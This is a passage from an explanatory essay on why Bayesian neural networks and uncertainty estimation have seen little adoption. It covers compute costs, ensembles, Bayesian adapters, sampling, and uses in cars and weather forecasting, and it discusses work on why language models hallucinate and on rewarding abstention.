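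Suppose a model uses as much compute for inference over its lifetime as for training, 1 unit each, for a total of 2. A method that needs no extra training compute but averages ten draws per token raises the total to 1 + 10 = 11. An ensemble of ten models multiplies both training and inference by ten, for a total of 20. A method that doubles training compute but needs only one pass per token raises the total to 3. The claim that a Bayesian method takes no more compute to train than an ordinary one therefore leaves out inference, which may account for most of the total.

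### When each example appears only once

At the Dagstuhl meeting, Laurence Aitchison argued that pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, would gain little from Bayesian methods even if they required little compute. As Fortuin and colleagues summarize his argument, ordinary maximum-likelihood training has the same objective as Bayesian model averaging as long as the model sees each example once. Aitchison (2024) explains the reasoning in *Why you don't overfit, and don't need Bayes*.

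Let $Q(y \mid x)$ be the probability that a model gives to the next token $y$ after the text $x$. The quantity to minimise is the loss on new text,

$$\mathcal{L}(Q) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\text{true}}\bigl[\log Q(y \mid x)\bigr].$$

Nobody knows the true distribution of text, so Bayesian methods average this loss over all the distributions that the data leave plausible, weighted by the posterior. Because the logarithmic score is proper, the forecast that minimises the averaged loss is the average of the probabilities under the same weights, known as the Bayesian model average. If two equally plausible distributions give the next token probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the best forecast is 0.7.

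Ordinary training can pursue the same objective without a posterior. If the example $(x_i, y_i)$ is new, the current weights $w$ cannot have adapted to it, so its loss is a fair sample of the loss on new text:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log Q_w(y_i \mid x_i) \,\big|\, w\bigr] = \mathcal{L}(Q_w).$$

Each training step therefore moves, on average, in a direction that lowers the loss on new text. The equation no longer holds on a second pass through the data, because the weights now depend on the example. A model that has partly memorised a sentence has a lower loss on it than on a similar new one, and further training can make the model overconfident, as happened with the image classifiers of 2017. By contrast, OpenAI's GPT-4 had well-calibrated next-token probabilities after pretraining, which Aitchison cites as support.

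The argument is persuasive about overfitting, but it has two gaps. First, Bayesian and ordinary training can share an objective and still give different results, because a finite amount of text leaves some weights uncertain. The Bayesian average accounts for that uncertainty, while ordinary training ends with a single set of weights. The second gap, which matters more for safety, is that $\mathcal{L}$ is an average over text like the training text, so rare situations hardly affect it and absent ones do not affect it at all. A model could minimise it perfectly and still be confidently wrong about an unfamiliar request. Its output also would not show whether a probability of 0.5 came from ambiguity or ignorance. Aitchison limits the conclusion to overfitting and calibration, and expects Bayesian methods to remain useful where training has to repeat a small dataset, as often happens in post-training,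 the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant.

### When the text runs out

Developers may also have to repeat data during pretraining. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that each year the supply of web text grows by about 3% while the computation used for pretraining quadruples. They asked how to get the best model from a fixed 200 million tokens if computation were unlimited. With standard settings, making more passes over the data or adding more weights eventually increased the loss on new text. Raising weight decay to as much as about 30 times its usual value fixed this for single models, but ensembles still did better. The table gives the estimated limits of the loss, where lower is better.

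| What grows without limit | Estimated loss |
|---|---|
| Size of one model | 3.43 |
| Number of 300-million-weight models | 3.34 |
| Number of such models, with settings chosen for large ensembles | 3.27 |

An ensemble of three models beat the estimated limit for a single model of any size. The best settings for large ensembles used more passes over the data and less weight decay, so each member overfitted more. In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026) found a similar advantage at equal computation. An ensemble of four small models had a loss 0.16 lower than one model of twice the width, so it gave the correct token about 17% more probability on average.

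The theory that Yang and colleagues developed for a simpler kind of model explains why. The squared error of an ensemble of $E$ members is

$$C + \frac{V}{E},$$

where $C$ is the error that all members share and $V$ is the variance between them. If $C = 1$ and $V = 0.8$, one model has an error of 1.8 and four have an error of 1.2. In their analysis, long training on repeated data makes $V$ grow while $C$ stays bounded, so averaging removes the part that gets worse. No number of members removes $C$. Nor does disagreement reveal it, because the members make those errors together.

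These results weaken the case against ensembles in pretraining, but they concern accuracy, and neither study tested whether disagreement between models warns of mistakes. Both also used far less text than the trillions of tokens used to train a commercial model. Kim and colleagues also trained a single 300-million-weight model to imitate an ensemble of eight, and it kept 83% of the improvement. A company would probably choose the single model because it needs only one pass per token. But it produces only one prediction, so the disagreement between the eight is lost.

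### Treating only some weights as random

One way to keep several predictions with less computation is to give only some of the weights a distribution and fix the rest. Researchers had usually regarded this as a compromise, but Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues argued in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2023) that nothing is lost. They proved that a wide enough network that predicts $n$ numbers needs only $n$ random biases to match any continuous distribution of outputs. This works because a fixed function can produce random outputs if one of its inputs is random. For example, a function can forecast rain with probability 0.7 by taking a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and answering "rain" if it is below 0.7. A large ordinary network can approximate such a function, provided the randomness enters before the last layer and the network preserves the information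 in the input.

This proof concerns what a network can represent, but training may not produce that representation. It also concerns the distribution of outputs for a given input, which could reflect only noise in the labels. A network can reproduce that noise exactly and still provide no signal that an input was absent from its training data.

Across four inference methods and eight datasets, Sharma and colleagues found no consistent benefit from making every weight random. The table shows their results for variational inference on a large image classifier, where the loss is the negative log-likelihood.

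| Random weights | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 loss | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | 0.187 | 79.3% | 0.862 |
| All | 94.7% | 0.214 | 77.7% | 0.944 |
| First layer | 95.7% | 0.187 | 79.5% | 0.861 |
| Last block and output layer | 95.6% | 0.168 | 79.0% | 0.834 |

The fully random network was the worst in every column, even though other researchers had tuned its settings and nobody had tuned those of the partly random networks. In a one-dimensional test, using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to sample only the first layer's weights captured the uncertainty in a gap between groups of data about as well as sampling every weight, and training was about seven times faster. When the random weights were modeled as independent Gaussians, a network with a random output layer was far more uncertain in such a gap than a network with 200 times as many random weights.

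For a language model, the saving in computation depends on which layers have random weights. Suppose the model has 80 layers and only the last four are random. For ten draws, the first 76 layers run once per token and the last four run ten times, for a total of 116 layer computations instead of 800. Ten draws therefore take about 1.45 times as much computation as one. If the first layer is random, every later layer also has to run ten times.

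If a network with a few random weights predicts as well as one with a distribution over all its weights, then the good predictions did not come from approximating the full posterior. Eric Nalisnick, one of Sharma's co-authors, ended a talk at Dagstuhl by questioning whether a fully Bayesian treatment of a neural network can ever be beneficial.

### Bayesian adapters

Most Bayesian work on language models uses low-rank adapters, small sets of extra weights that engineers train on top of a frozen model. For a frozen weight matrix $W_0$, the adapted matrix is

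$$W = W_0 + BA,$$

where $B$ is tall and narrow and $A$ is short and wide. If $W_0$ has 8,192 rows and columns, it contains about 67 million weights. With a rank of 8, $B$ and $A$ together contain 131,072, or 0.2% as many. At that ratio, an adapter for the 70-billion-weight model takes about 0.28 GB, and ten adapters take 2.8 GB instead of the 1.4 TB for ten full models.

This is small enough for older Bayesian methods, such as the Laplace approximation. The full matrix of curvatures is still large, since $A$ alone has 65,536 weights and therefore 4.3 billion pairs of weights. A common shortcut, the Kronecker factorisation, replaces this matrix with the product of an 8 × 8 matrix and an 8,192 × 8,192 matrix, which together have 67 million entries. Other methods apply variational inference to the adapter, much as Bayes by Backprop does. Bayesian adapters now have a dedicated benchmark, *Bayesian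 Adaptation Gym* (2026).

*Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) reports one of the larger tests, on the 14-billion-weight Qwen3 model. The method averaged four draws from a Kronecker-factored posterior. On two sets of multiple-choice science questions, expected calibration error fell from 4.30% to 3.30% and from 5.04% to 3.40%, and accuracy was at least as high as with ordinary adapters. On the smaller Llama 2, the method was also better calibrated than adapters with MC dropout on all six benchmarks, so its gain came from more than the random noise that dropout also adds.

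The gains are modest for four times as many passes. Adapters save storage and training, but they usually change layers throughout the model, so each draw needs a pass through almost all of it. Temperature scaling also improves calibration and needs only one pass. An adapter's posterior describes only uncertainty about what the model learned in fine-tuning, because the billions of frozen weights remain a point estimate. If the base model learned an error in pretraining that the fine-tuning data don't address, every draw is likely to share it.

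### Ensembles that specialise

Cordero-Encinar, Tyukin and Duncan (2026), in *Soft Specialists*, trained eight to ten adapters together on one frozen model, so that the adapters could take different sides where the data conflict. For each training example, the loss is

$$\ell_\alpha = -\frac{1}{\alpha}\log\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i^{\,\alpha}\right),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that adapter $i$ gives to the correct answer and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, this becomes the average loss of the individual adapters, as in ordinary variational inference. At $\alpha = 1$ it is the loss of their averaged prediction.

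The choice of $\alpha$ matters when no single adapter suits all of the data. Suppose a generalist assigns a probability of 0.3 to the correct answer on each of two questions, while two specialists each assign 0.9 on a different one of the questions and 0.01 on the other. Ordinary variational inference averages the specialists' losses, which corresponds to a probability of $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.01} \approx 0.095$, so the generalist scores better. With $\alpha = 1$, the loss is computed from the specialists' averaged prediction of 0.455, so they score better. The switch happens at about $\alpha = 0.56$.

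The researchers then measured how often each of ten adapters refused requests. The table gives the variance of the refusal rates between adapters. The largest possible value is 0.25, when half the adapters always refuse and half never do.

| Base model | $\alpha$ | Ordinary requests | Borderline requests | Clearly harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 0 | 0.006 | 0.054 | 0.050 |
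| Phi-3-mini | 0.8 | 0.005 | 0.118 | 0.052 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0 | 0.0003 | 0.045 | 0.020 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.8 | 0.0001 | 0.096 | 0.022 |
| Nemotron-3-8B | 0 | 0.00001 | 0.060 | 0.047 |
| Nemotron-3-8B | 0.8 | 0.00001 | 0.141 | 0.046 |

With $\alpha = 0.8$, the adapters' disagreement roughly doubled on borderline requests and barely changed on others. A developer could use this signal to send difficult requests to a stricter filter or a person. But the adapters disagree more partly because the loss rewards them for being different, and the table does not show whether they disagree most on the requests that the model handles wrongly. Agreement also did not guarantee safety, since the Qwen2 adapters had low variance on clearly harmful requests but refused only 26% of them at $\alpha = 0.8$.

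### Variational training at the usual price

Variational inference for whole networks also now requires far fewer computing resources. *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (Shen, Daheim and colleagues, 2024) introduced an optimiser called IVON. The standard optimiser, Adam, already stores an extra number for each weight to set the size of its steps. IVON uses that space to store an estimate of the curvature, which also determines the width of the weight's Gaussian. The distribution therefore takes almost no extra memory during training.

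Shen and colleagues report that IVON matched or beat Adam when training image classifiers and GPT-2, a language model from 2019, with nearly the same amount of computation and better predictive uncertainty. This is a large improvement on 2019, when Ovadia and colleagues could hardly get variational inference to work on ImageNet. IVON also removes the extra training computation that had counted against Bayes by Backprop. But it still uses an independent Gaussian for every weight, averaging predictions over several draws still takes several passes, and GPT-2 is tiny by the standards of 2026.

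Yingzhen Li claimed at Dagstuhl that some Bayesian networks would soon need no more computing resources than ordinary ones. Li's method describes the distribution over a large set of weights with a much smaller set of numbers, and in theory takes less time and memory than an ordinary network. These theoretical savings had yet to produce faster speeds on real graphics processors, a problem Li said the field had largely ignored.

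### The case for sampling

Sommer and Rügamer go further and argue that sampling from the posterior now takes about as much computation as optimisation. Older samplers spent much of their time looking for a region of good weight settings. Newer ones first train several networks in the usual way, then start a sampling chain from each. From these starting points, sampling takes roughly as long as the training did, whereas it used to take 10 or 100 times as long.

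In their own demonstration, on a small regression dataset called airfoil, one chain of 1,000 draws predicted about as well as an ensemble of 35 networks and took less time. Each network had fewer than 700 weights, so the 70-billion-weight model is about a hundred million times larger. Sampling every weight of that model would take roughly as much compute as a second pretraining run.

They also collected results from larger networks. The comparison method is a deep ensemble in the first two rows, an average of weights from one training run in the third, and ordinary training in the last.

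| Network and task | Weights sampled | Loss, comparison | Loss, sampling | Second measure | Comparison | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual network, CIFAR-10 | 11.2 million | 0.30 | 0.26 | Accuracy | 90% | 91% |
| Vision transformer, Imagenette | 22 million | 0.99 | 0.77 | Accuracy | 77% | 77% |
| Wide convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 73 million | 0.56 | 0.31 | Calibration error | 1.4% | 0.5% |
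| Llama 3, fine-tuning | 218 million of 8 billion | 4.20 | 4.40 | Detection of unfamiliar text | 0.80 | 0.95 |

The Llama 3 result, from a 2025 paper by Samuel Duffield and colleagues, is the most relevant to safety. The detection score is the probability that the model is more uncertain about a random unfamiliar text than about a familiar one, so the rise from 0.80 to 0.95 is a big improvement. But the loss on English text rose by 0.20, which means the model assigned about 18% less probability to the actual next token on average. Few companies would accept that in a product they sell for the quality of its text. But they could use the ordinary model to generate text and the sampled one only to flag unfamiliar inputs.

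Sommer and Rügamer admit that prediction is the main practical obstacle. Even when ten processors share the work, predictions from recent sampled networks can take up to 1,000 times as long as those from one ordinary network. They propose compressing a large set of samples into a small, informative one, which is still a research problem. They are less worried about storage, arguing that any organisation able to train a model like GPT-5 can afford the disks to keep several copies. This is a fair point about disks, but the copies also have to be in fast memory when the model runs, and that is much more expensive.

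They also concede that the benefit for open-ended text is unclear. Many continuations of "My favourite colour is" are reasonable, so a spread of outputs is a poor measure of the model's epistemic uncertainty. They see more benefit in tasks with a fixed set of answers, such as medical triage, where a distribution over labels has a clear meaning.

### Whether cost explains the outcome

Laboratories already run a model many times per question when this improves the answer. In 2022 Xuezhi Wang and colleagues at Google had a model write 40 solutions to each maths problem and took the most common answer. This raised the score of a 540-billion-weight model on one set of school problems by almost 18 percentage points. Generating 40 answers with one model takes as many runs as generating one answer with each of 40 draws of the weights, so a fortyfold increase in computation for prediction is not prohibitive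 in itself.

Repeated answers are a poor substitute for a Bayesian average, though, because they all come from the same weights. If those weights give a wrong answer a probability of 0.99, nearly all 40 answers will be that wrong answer. Bayesian neural networks were supposed to expose this kind of error. But repeated sampling needs only one copy of the model in memory and no change to training, and any test of accuracy shows its benefit immediately.

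In *Bayesian Deep Learning is Needed in the Age of Large-Scale AI*, Papamarkou, Skoularidou and colleagues (2024) support the Bayesian approach but call scalability the major obstacle to its adoption. They accept that unless estimating uncertainty takes no more computation than a point estimate, it may be wiser to use the computation to improve predictions. They add that being able to train ensemble members in parallel helps little, because even leading companies struggle to find enough graphics processors to train one large model.

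Cost is therefore enough to explain why nobody trains ten copies of a frontier model or samples all of its weights, but not why the methods that need little extra computation have remained marginal. Ten adapters add 2% to the memory of the 70-billion-weight model, and random weights in the last few layers increase the computation for a pass by less than half. In triage, reading a 1,000-token patient record with ten adapters takes about as much computation as having one model read it and write 9,000 tokens of reasoning, which companies routinely pay for. A hospital could afford ten adapters if they reliably caught dangerous mistakes that one model missed.

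The evidence for such a benefit is thin. In tests on language models, Bayesian methods lowered calibration error by one or two percentage points, produced more disagreement on borderline requests, and detected unfamiliar text better but with worse predictions. Papamarkou and 24 colleagues, including many of the field's leaders, wrote in 2024 that "more meaningful applications are needed" to show that Bayesian deep learning goes beyond proof of concept.

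## 2018–2026: What deployed systems use instead and the incentives behind the choice

Even the Bayesian methods that need little computation stayed marginal, so computing demands cannot be the only reason for low adoption. Other possible reasons are what developers already use for safety, how others score their work, and whether developers would gain anything from a network's warnings. Companies rarely publish the details of their safety systems, so the clearest evidence of low adoption comes from researchers who wish it were higher. Arbel and colleagues wrote in 2023 that adoption in industry "remains limited". In 2024, Papamarkou and colleagues called mainstream adoption "sluggish on both the research and application fronts".

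Papamarkou and colleagues also list a dozen fields in which Bayesian deep learning has shown "substantial potential", but two of the works they cite are not examples of deployed systems. For autonomous driving, they cite a 2017 research agenda by McAllister and colleagues. For healthcare, their citations include an eye-scan benchmark by Band and colleagues, who found that existing methods fell short of their promise.

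### What carmakers considered

Researchers in the car industry knew the methods well. Houben, Abrecht and colleagues (2021), in *Inspect, Understand, Overcome*, surveyed ways of making neural networks safer. Their team included staff from Volkswagen, BMW, Audi, Opel, Bosch and Continental. They called MC dropout a "working horse of safe ML" and, much as Gal had, described its purpose as helping a network detect when an input is unlike anything it has learned. They also listed its drawbacks, including confident wrong predictions, less varied estimates than those of deep ensembles, and 20 to 100 times as much computation.

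Uncertainty estimation was only one of nine groups of methods in the survey by Houben and colleagues. Others included better selection of training data, training on deliberately misleading inputs, formal verification, and tools for inspecting what a network has learned. The researchers expected the safety argument for a complex system to combine many of these methods, because most address only one weakness.

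Some alternatives can expose a mistake without any distribution over weights. A car can compare its camera data with data from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. It can also compare successive images, since a pedestrian detected in the frames before and after a gap was probably there throughout. Comparing images would not help if the network does not recognise an overturned lorry in any frame. A second type of sensor might, because it can detect an obstacle without identifying it.

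The Bayesian approach got as far as simulated driving. In *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, Michelmore, Wicker, Gal and colleagues (2019) trained networks to steer a car directly from camera images. They note that averaging steering choices can be dangerous. If a car meets an obstacle in the middle of the road, steering left and steering right may be equally good, but the average of the two is straight ahead, into the obstacle.

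Michelmore and colleagues measured how much of the network's probability lay close to the steering angle it had chosen. If the network gives left and right a probability of 0.5 each, at most half of the probability is near whichever one it chooses, and the system can treat the decision as unsafe. They tested MC dropout, variational inference and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, giving distributions only to the weights in the last few layers. They reported that these estimates could help avoid a high percentage of collisions.

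They also estimated the probability that a car would stay safe for a given time, by running the simulator repeatedly and counting the safe runs. To get within $\theta$ of the true probability, except with a chance of at most $\gamma$, they need

$$n > \frac{1}{2\theta^2}\ln\frac{2}{\gamma}$$

runs. For an error of 5 percentage points and $\gamma = 0.05$, this is 738 runs. For an error of 0.1 percentage points it is about 1.8 million. Sharper methods need fewer, but even with them it takes about 3 million runs without a single failure to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below one in a million. This part of the method works equally well for an ordinary network, because it only counts outcomes.

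The tests were also far from real traffic. The images were greyscale, 64 by 48 pixels, and all the training data came from a simulation of clear weather at noon. The scenarios were a right turn on a roundabout and a straight road with or without a stationary vehicle. Michelmore and colleagues described earlier demonstrations as small too, including one with a one-fifth-scale car on an oval track.

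### What the car safety specification requires

In December 2024 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, a specification for AI in mass-produced road vehicles. It extends two older standards. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a failed chip, and ISO 21448 with systems that work as designed but whose design is inadequate for the situation. The 2016 Florida crash resembles the second kind of failure, since the braking system was never designed for crossing traffic and NHTSA found no defect in it.

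One clause of the 2024 specification covers deriving safety requirements "to manage uncertainty". Others cover metrics and thresholds, and safety measures while the vehicle is in use. So the car industry has accepted part of the argument that advocates of Bayesian neural networks made after 2015. But ISO writes that the guidance is not restricted to specific AI methods. It also considers detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk impossible, because applications vary so much and the technology changes so quickly. Each manufacturer instead has to build an assurance argument, a structured case, backed by evidence, that its system is safe enough.

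A manufacturer could include a Bayesian network in that argument, but ISO is explicitly neutral between methods, and the specification's stated scope doesn't require one. A manufacturer that included one would presumably have to show that the network's uncertainty is reliable on unfamiliar roads, which the experiments on shifted data left in doubt. A second sensor or a restriction to motorways may be easier to defend, though this is an inference about how engineers choose.

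### Frontier models and a different kind of danger

Developers of frontier language models mainly use other protections. Before release, they test whether a model has dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. They also train models to refuse harmful requests, run separate classifiers to detect misuse, and let outside organisations test the models.

Gal's concern in 2016 was mistakes on unfamiliar inputs, and most of this work addresses a different problem. A model that gives a terrorist correct instructions makes no factual mistake, and a better estimate of its uncertainty would not stop it. The same is true of a model that competently pursues the wrong goal. This is probably an important reason Bayesian networks have a small role in frontier safety, though it is an inference from what the protections do.

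Bayesian uncertainty estimates could still help against misuse, because a misuse classifier can make mistakes. If someone disguises a harmful request in an unusual way, high uncertainty could send the conversation to a stricter check. Papamarkou and colleagues suggest using Bayesian methods to address false statements by language models and adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. But an attacker can search for inputs on which the classifier is both wrong and confident. Arbel and colleagues report that Bayesian networks are typically far behind the best defences against adversarial attacks.

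### Weather forecasting

Weather forecasters routinely use ensembles. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run them in its regular service since 1992, and its main ensemble has 51 members. One starts from the best estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, and the other 50 start from slightly different states. If 15 of the 51 produce a gale in the North Sea, the raw estimate of the chance of a gale there is about 29%.

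Running a weather model 51 times takes a lot of computing, but a weather service can soon check whether the resulting probabilities are accurate. Suppose it forecasts a 30% chance of rain on 1,000 occasions. If the forecasts are calibrated and the occasions are independent, it should rain on about 300 of them, and rarely on fewer than 270 or more than 330, so a count of 400 would reveal a problem. A carmaker can't check its crash predictions as quickly. If its software predicts a crash risk of one in a million per mile, the cars would have to travel about 10 million miles to have ten crashes, and by then the company may have changed the software.

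Forecasters also agreed early on how to score probabilities. The Brier score, which Ovadia and colleagues used for image classifiers, comes from a 1950 paper by Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. It is a proper scoring rule, which means forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they actually believe.

Some users also base decisions on the probabilities. If gritting a road costs 2,000 and prevents an expected loss of 20,000 when ice forms, a council should grit whenever the chance of ice is above 10%. A neighbouring council with a busier road might set its threshold at 2%. The two councils could not apply their different thresholds to a forecast that said only "no ice".

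Weather ensembles are weak evidence for Bayesian neural networks because they mostly represent uncertainty about the state of the atmosphere, which doesn't require a posterior over a network's weights. Raw ensembles are also often overconfident, and forecasters correct them using records of past forecasts. Still, their success suggests that operators will pay for many runs of a model when they can measure the benefit. Weather forecasting also has frequent feedback, agreed scores and users with clear decisions. All three are much weaker in the cases where Bayesian networks failed to spread, though the comparison cannot prove that they caused the difference in adoption.

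### The value of a warning

The value of a warning depends on how well the response to it works. Suppose that out of a million decisions by a car, ten would cause a crash, each with a loss of 100,000. A detector catches eight of the ten but also flags 1% of the harmless decisions, or about 10,000. If each false alarm costs 50 in needless braking and annoyed passengers, the total cost is 500,000. With a fallback that always works, the detector prevents losses of 800,000 and is worth having. If the fallback works only half the time, the detector prevents losses of 400,000, which is less than the false alarms cost.

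So a company may reasonably work on the fallback first, or on making the ten errors rarer. The calculation also leaves out a difference in incentives, since passengers notice 10,000 false alarms but nobody notices a crash that was prevented. NHTSA's finding that manufacturers designed their braking systems to avoid false activations fits this explanation, but it does not show that any company rejected Bayesian networks for this reason.

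When the danger is a false answer, language models have much easier fallbacks, such as replying "I don't know", requesting clarification or searching for the answer. If the lack of a safe response were the only problem, abstention should have become common in language models first.

### Benchmarks that reward guessing

Papamarkou and colleagues begin with an example from January 2024, when the chatbots Bing Chat and Llama 2 gave confident wrong answers to a question about sulphuric acid, written in a notation for molecules. They present such overconfidence as a problem that Bayesian deep learning could fix. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) instead attribute it to developers optimising their models for tests that reward guessing. Three of the paper's four researchers worked at OpenAI.

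"Why Language Models Hallucinate" describes a test in which DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, was asked for co-author Adam Kalai's birthday and told to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The correct date is in autumn.

Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for anything else. If a model's best guess has probability $p$ of being right, guessing has an expected score of $p$, while "I don't know" scores 0, so guessing is the better choice even when $p$ is 0.01. Kalai and colleagues show that abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker's posterior distribution over which answers the grader will accept.

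The result applies even to a model with perfect estimates of its own uncertainty, which would still guess. A Bayesian network might score higher if averaging over weights improved its answers, but it would earn no points for flagging the questions it could not answer.

Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks, including tests of graduate-level science, competition mathematics and software repair. Nine gave no credit for abstaining. The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades each response from 1 to 10, but even there "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer with invented details.

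Their proposed solution is to state a confidence target $t$ in each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. The expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when $p > t$. With $t = 0.9$, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model that is 95% sure expects 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5 points and should answer, while one that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 1.8 = −1 and should abstain.

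Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. The cautious one abstains on the other 40, while the guesser answers all 40 and gets 4 right.

| Confidence target | Points lost per wrong answer | Cautious model | Guesser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 60 | 64 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 60 | 28 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 60 | −260 |

Under ordinary grading, the model with 36 wrong answers ranks higher. Kalai and colleagues want to change the scoring of the main benchmarks because they think a few separate tests for false statements would have little influence by comparison. They cite the 2025 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, which found that such tests were not yet widely used.

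The scoring rules are well documented. The claim that they explain why models still answer confidently when uncertain is partly an inference, since the paper includes no experiment testing whether developers build different models when the benchmarks change. The inference is plausible, and three of the people making it worked for a company that competes on these benchmarks.

### Calibrated models that still make false statements

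Kalai and colleagues also explain why good calibration after pretraining does not prevent false statements. They compare writing true statements with the easier task of recognising them. Take an equal mix of valid statements and random errors, and use the language model as a classifier that accepts a statement if the model gives it more than a certain probability. If this classifier is wrong at a rate $e$, the share of errors in the text that the model generates is at least

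$$2e - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta,$$

where $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and $\delta$ is a measure of miscalibration. For birthdays, each person has 364 wrong dates and only one right one, so the second term is less than one percentage point. If the classifier is wrong 10% of the time and the model is well calibrated, at least 19% of its statements about birthdays are false.

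"Why Language Models Hallucinate" estimates a minimum error rate for facts without any pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays.

A calibrated model can still state falsehoods. If it has no information about someone's birthday, it is calibrated when it gives each date a probability of about 1/365. When it generates a sentence, it picks one date and states it as fact. A Bayesian average over weights would also spread the probability over the dates, and a program that sampled from the average would still state one of them. Both need a further step that makes the system answer "I don't know" when the probability is widely spread.

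The information needed for that step is often available. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier findings that a model's internal activity helps predict whether its answers are true, and that inconsistent answers, such as DeepSeek-V3's three different dates, can reveal a fabrication. Comparing answers works when the model never learned the fact, but not when it repeats the same false answer every time.

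### Rewarding abstention directly

Later stages of training can make the problem worse. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that human raters often prefer fluent, confident answers to hedged ones. A reward model, the network trained to imitate those raters' judgments, learns the same preference. It then scores a plausible made-up answer higher than an admission of ignorance, so training pushes the language model towards sounding sure.

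If rewards are the cause, changing them should help, and *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence that it does. The researchers used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the reward depends on whether an answer passes an automatic check, and added a reward for saying "I don't know". Across several models and datasets, a moderate reward for this significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

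The reward for abstaining determines how confident a model should be before it answers. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention $r$, the model should answer whenever its probability of being correct, $p$, is greater than $r$. With $r = 0.3$ it should abstain below 30% confidence, and with $r = 0.9$ it should abstain on nearly every difficult question. This is Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule on a different scale, with $r$ in place of $t$.

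These results favour the explanation based on rewards over the idea that models are overconfident mainly because they lack a posterior. The training method does not put a distribution over the weights, yet it produces a model that abstains. But it teaches abstention on the kinds of questions that appear in training. A model could learn to abstain on obscure birthdays and still give confident wrong answers to an unfamiliar type of medical question. Kalai and colleagues list distribution shift among the causes of error. Bayesian researchers could still show an advantage under distribution shift, and changing the benchmarks would help them, because a model with more accurate values of $p$ would score higher, whether or not it used Bayesian methods to get them.

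### No agreed test for Bayesian methods

According to Arbel and colleagues, researchers have no single benchmark dataset for comparing Bayesian neural networks. Most papers use handwritten digits, the small CIFAR photographs or small regression problems, and leave out ImageNet because the computation is too expensive for most researchers. The eye-scan benchmark by Band and colleagues was closer to real use, but Arbel and colleagues report that other researchers have not widely adopted it.

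Researchers also disagree on what to measure. Bayesian networks sometimes improve accuracy and sometimes reduce it. They most consistently beat ordinary networks on calibration. They can look much better than ordinary networks that haven't been corrected with temperature scaling or a similar method, but Arbel and colleagues find that the gains become marginal when every network gets the correction before the test. An engineer deciding what to deploy would care about the comparison between corrected networks, since the correction is easy to apply.

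Papamarkou and colleagues attribute the lack of agreement to the difficulty of defining the field's goals. They say standard image benchmarks focus on predictive accuracy, where non-Bayesian methods usually do better. They would prefer tests in which a program makes a series of decisions, such as choosing which experiment to run next. They also admit that Bayesian methods take more effort to apply than standard deep learning software. This adds work for an engineering team even when the extra computation is small.

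Participants in the 2024 Dagstuhl seminar also criticised the reliance on image benchmarks, and they proposed deriving scores from the costs and benefits of real decisions. Such scores would fill a gap, because a hospital can infer little from a better log-likelihood about how many patients the improvement would help.

Less convincingly, Fortuin and colleagues also recommend benchmarks that are difficult for deep learning but that Bayesian methods can handle. Such tests could show where Bayesian methods are useful. But if researchers choose the tasks because their own method does well on them, success will not persuade a company with a different problem.

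The lack of agreed tests is therefore well documented, by people who had good reason to want the field to look strong. It is harder to establish how much this held back adoption. Better tests would have made a large benefit easier to see, but they might just as easily have confirmed that the benefit was small.

### The debate about language models

At Dagstuhl, participants also debated the motion that "Bayes is useless if we cannot scale to LLMs" (large language models). Supporters argued that Bayesian methods had to scale to such models to stay relevant. Opponents replied that the methods are valuable where data are scarce, and that they provide a theory of decisions as well as a way to train networks. They mentioned scientific experiments and clinical trials, and suggested that a language model could itself serve as a prior.

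The opponents have a good case against the word "useless", but their examples give weaker support to Bayesian neural networks as a safety tool. A clinical trial can use Bayes' rule without any neural network. Papamarkou and colleagues concede that in scientific discovery, researchers who want a Bayesian method still prefer Gaussian processes, an older kind of model that puts a distribution directly on functions. The suggestion about priors leaves the language model's own weights as a point estimate.

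Another debate was about whether Bayes' theorem is "broken" for predictions with large models. Critics said that the theorem is meant for beliefs about real things, and that few people have beliefs about the 40-millionth weight of a network. Defenders blamed poor implementations and said Bayesian methods are valuable for adapting large models to small datasets. They reached no clear consensus.

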